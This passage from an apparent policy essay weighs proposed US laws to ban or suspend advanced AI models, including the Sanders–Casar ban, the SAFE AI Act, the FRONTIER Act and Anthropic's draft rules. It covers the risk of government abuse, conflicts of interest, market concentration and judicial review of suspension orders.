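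Supporters of the Sanders–Casar ban would reply that a short delay is useless if people cannot control the result. Amodei, who has a great deal of money at stake, argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since a prosecutor could prove that a system was superintelligent only after somebody had built it. To work in advance, the ban would have to forbid earlier steps, such as automated research or very large training runs, and it would then be much more like the limits in the SAFE AI Act.

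### Who would hold the power

A government that can block any advanced model decides which companies may compete and what their products may do. Officials could misuse this power, like a kill switch, to punish a company. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. The two actions may have been unrelated, but a company in that position can't easily tell whether they were.

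The SAFE AI Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The choice of official matters because a secretary could have a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about chip exports to China. His department says it followed proper procedure in the case that drew the most criticism. The investigation may clear him, but the law would have to work even under a secretary who did have such a conflict.

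Strict rules can also entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than their rivals. If only three firms were allowed to run the most capable models, their executives would gain influence over everyone who depended on those models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration makes society more fragile, because a single failure or theft affects far more people.

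One reply is that the heads of a few companies already hold this power. They decide what to build and whether to release it, and voters cannot remove them. The bills would move some of these decisions to officials whom Congress can question and courts can overrule. The bills would also exempt most small firms. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposed rules cover a developer of very large models only if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

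This answers the worry about small firms better than the worry about abuse by the government. Anthropic's draft has the best safeguard against such abuse because a judge must approve every suspension, while the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have so far promised "due process" only in general terms. Congress could combine the two. The Secretary could halt a model at once on the embedded evaluators' evidence, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge could use a lower threshold than Anthropic proposes, such as clear evidence that the company cannot reliably stop the system. An official with a grudge could still make a company lose two weeks of business, but that is shorter than the 19 days for which Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, when no judge was involved.
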